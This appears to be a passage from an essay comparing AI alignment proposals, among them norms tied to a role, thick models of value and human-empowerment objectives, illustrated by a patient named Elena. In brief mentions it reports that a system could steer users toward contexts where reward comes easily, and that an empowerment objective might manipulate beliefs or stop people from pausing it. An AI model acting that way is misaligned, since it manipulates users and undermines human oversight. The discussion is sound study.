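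The last two constraints fit Elena's case well. If she believes that no specialist is within reach, she is now wrong, and the assistant may correct her. Because it does not know what she would want after that, it should help her keep her place on the specialist's list while she thinks. Checking for later regret helps less, because she may be glad of the operation if she has it, but may also say that she was fine without it if she never hears of the specialist.

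The limit on influence can work against Elena, because even a good change in her preferences can exceed it if the change lasts long enough. Kanwal and Tran measure the distance between a person's expected preferences with the system and under the reference policy, then add up this distance over time. Suppose Elena's wish to see the specialist rises from 2 to 5 on a ten-point scale and stays there, but would have stayed at 2 without the assistant. The total grows by 3 every month, so it reaches a limit of 30 after ten months, even though she changed her mind only once.

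Kanwal and Tran admit that comparing a person with how they would have developed without the system is not enough when existing preferences reflect discrimination, addiction or violence. They allow other standards of comparison, possibly a human tutor in education. For Elena, the standard might be a good district nurse, and the designer would then have to decide what a good nurse would do.

The system would still have to learn all four layers of Elena's preferences, her beliefs, and how both would develop with and without the assistant. It would have to infer these from what she says and does, and her answers may depend on how it asks. Kanwal and Tran also do not say how large each limit should be. They present the proposal as a sketch and report no trial of it.

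### Norms for the assistant's role

Tan and colleagues argue that an AI system should follow the norms that suit its role, and that a general assistant should live up to the ideal of a good assistant. Such an assistant is open about its uncertainty over what people want. It helps them make hard choices without claiming to know which option is best, lets their values grow without manipulating them, and refuses to harm others. On this view, preferences are still useful as evidence about how to help, but satisfying them is no longer the goal.

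Tan and colleagues think that existing training already works partly this way. Annotators who compare chatbot replies usually judge them by standards such as helpfulness or truthfulness, not by what they personally want from a chatbot. A system that instead learned a separate reward for each context and added them up would gain by steering people towards contexts where rewards come easily. It would earn more reward by keeping Elena on painkiller reminders, which always go well, than by opening a difficult conversation about surgery.

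A norm for health assistants might be to tell patients when a treatment they once asked for becomes available, and to accept their answer. An assistant could follow this norm with Elena's medical history and her reply, without a theory of whether the earlier or the present Elena is the real one.

Most of the elicitation now happens when the norm is drafted. Tan and colleagues want the people an AI system affects to negotiate its norms, on terms that each of them can accept. But if the drafters ask patients in villages like Elena's what they expect from a health service, the patients may ask for very little. Tan and colleagues suggest ways to compensate, such as giving more weight to those who stand to suffer most, or using norms that people would agree to in a hypothetical fair negotiation. A hypothetical negotiation does not depend on the patients' low expectations, but someone has to decide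 what people would agree to in it.

Li (2026), in *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*, points to another drawback. Taking part in such a process is work, and communities with good social infrastructure can do it better, so participation could make existing inequalities worse. Elena's village, for example, may have no organisation that could send someone to take part.

Parts of this proposal are in use. Developers train models on written principles, and in some projects members of the public have helped write the principles. These projects have shown that a model can learn from principles a group chose, but they have not tested whether the people with the lowest expectations end up with better help.

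### Recording why something matters

A written norm can still be too vague. *Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a system that must "be helpful" when a student asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Helping could mean giving the answers, refusing or explaining the ideas. A list of preferences has the opposite weakness, because it records what people chose but not why.

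They propose *thick models of value*, structured records of what people care about, why, and how one value relates to another. Such a model should leave out slogans, fads and addictions. They also want institutions to use these models, because values can get lost as they are passed up an organisation. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes a platform's count of daily users, then a company's quarterly revenue. The hospital software that used patients' spending in place of their needs lost information in the same way.

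The best-developed example is a trial by Klingefjord and colleagues, which Edelman and colleagues describe. A language model interviewed people about how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asked them to reflect on what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Some participants at first cited the Bible and wanted to tell her not to have one, but then focused on whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. Participants then judged whether moving from one value to another in that situation would make a person wiser, and the researchers combined these judgements into a network called a moral graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89 per cent thought the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

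In an interview like this, Elena might say that she wants to be able to walk to her sister's house, and that she does not want to be a burden. The first is a good reason to tell her about the specialist. The second is harder to interpret, since it could be a value she would defend or a habit she learned from a clinic that kept turning her away. Edelman and colleagues propose that a new value improves on an old one if it corrects an error or omission in it. But in a moral graph, other participants would judge whether Elena has made an error, and most of them may always have had a doctor nearby.

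The proposal does address why the village had no specialist. Edelman and colleagues suggest, for example, intermediaries that bargain on behalf of thousands of people and pay companies according to how much their services improve customers' lives. Such a scheme would require finding out what a better life means to each customer and measuring it in a way that companies cannot game. The 89 per cent figure shows that people accepted a way of collecting values, but not that an assistant using those values would help them more. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical".

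### Protecting what people are able to do

An assistant that sends Elena reminders for years does what she asked, but may also make her less likely to reconsider it. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) warns that an AI system can act on a person's stated aim while reducing their ability to revise it. One response is to design the system to support that ability.

*Beneficent Intelligence* (London and Heidari, 2023) bases a formal framework on Sen's and Nussbaum's work. Under it, an AI system benefits people by making them better able to pursue their life plans and well-being while respecting their rights. The paper defines unjustified paternalism as a failure, alongside coercion, deception, exploitation and domination. To apply the framework, the assistant would have to learn Elena's plans, and people may adapt their plans to what seems possible.

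Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, try to avoid asking. Their system does not estimate what a person wants. It considers many goals the person might have, and uses a model of human behaviour to predict how likely the person would be to reach each one if they had it. With the settings they suggest, and leaving out a discount for delay, a person's power in bits is

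log₂(C₁² + C₂² + C₃² + …)

where each C is the probability of reaching one possible goal. Squaring the probabilities makes two certain options worth more than four coin tosses. The table applies the formula to Elena.

| What Elena can do | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Carry on as now for certain, or see a specialist with probability 0.1 | 1.01 | 0.01 |
| Carry on as now for certain, or see a specialist with probability 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.86 |
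| See a specialist for certain, with no way to decline | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Carry on with any of three brands of painkiller, or see a specialist with probability 0.1 | 3.01 | 1.59 |

The first three rows are encouraging. The assistant increases Elena's power by arranging transport to the specialist, even though she has not asked for it, and would reduce her power by forcing her to go. Across a population, the formula also rewards shifting power from people with more of it to people with less. But the formula counts every possible goal alike, which is a serious problem. In the last row, two more brands of painkiller therefore add more power than a realistic chance of treatment.

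A designer could avoid this by listing only goals that matter, but would need something like Nussbaum's list and face the same charge of paternalism. Heitzig and Potham suggest deriving the possible goals from what language models have learned about people in general. A general list would not shrink just because Elena's hopes had shrunk, but it would reflect whatever most people write about, which may not include what matters in her village.

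Their paper consists of proofs and simple examples. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (2025) tests an objective of this kind in a small grid world. It warns that a system with such an objective might manipulate people's beliefs, or sometimes prevent them from pausing it, if this increased total human power.

The most practical trial, *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025), used a simpler method. It trained a coding assistant to write only the predictable parts of a program and leave the decisions to the programmer. A language model estimates how likely each next piece of text is, and the assistant learns to stop before the combined probability falls below a threshold. If the next four pieces have probabilities of 95, 90, 90 and 30 per cent, the combined probability is 77 per cent for the first three and 23 per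 cent for all four. With a threshold of 50 per cent, the assistant stops after the third piece.

In a study with 18 people, 78 per cent preferred this assistant to a strong alternative. Participants accepted its suggestions 31 per cent more often and later deleted 26 per cent fewer of the characters they had accepted. The training needed no ratings and no guess at the programmer's goal, although the researchers asked people which assistant they preferred to judge the result.

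The method works for programming because the predictable parts are mostly routine. The most predictable thing about Elena is that she will not ask for a specialist. An assistant that applied the same method to her would renew the painkillers and do nothing more, treating the result of fifteen years without care as a routine matter she would be glad to hand over.

### If Elena says no

Each of the four proposals gives the assistant some reason to tell Elena about the specialist. It is less clear what the assistant should do if she declines.

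More options do not always change what people want. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still preferred a subordinate position after they gained access to small loans. It argues that neither Nussbaum's account of adaptation nor rational choice among poor options fully explains this, and looks for the explanation in people's need for recognition from others. If Elena's neighbours admire her for never complaining, they will still admire her for it when she can get a free ride to the next town.

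*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a large study of real conversations with AI assistants, found that some had the potential to disempower users. It suggests that assistants could check in with people from time to time, as friends do. Frequent check-ins would pressure Elena, but an assistant that never checked in would be holding her to a single answer. Her reason for declining surgery is a better guide to when to ask again than a fixed timetable. If she can't afford the bus, the assistant should ask again when the clinic offers transport. If she thinks the operation is dangerous, it can tell her the actual risk and let her reconsider. If she says she has a good life and does not want surgery, it should believe her, and perhaps mention once a year that the specialist still comes.
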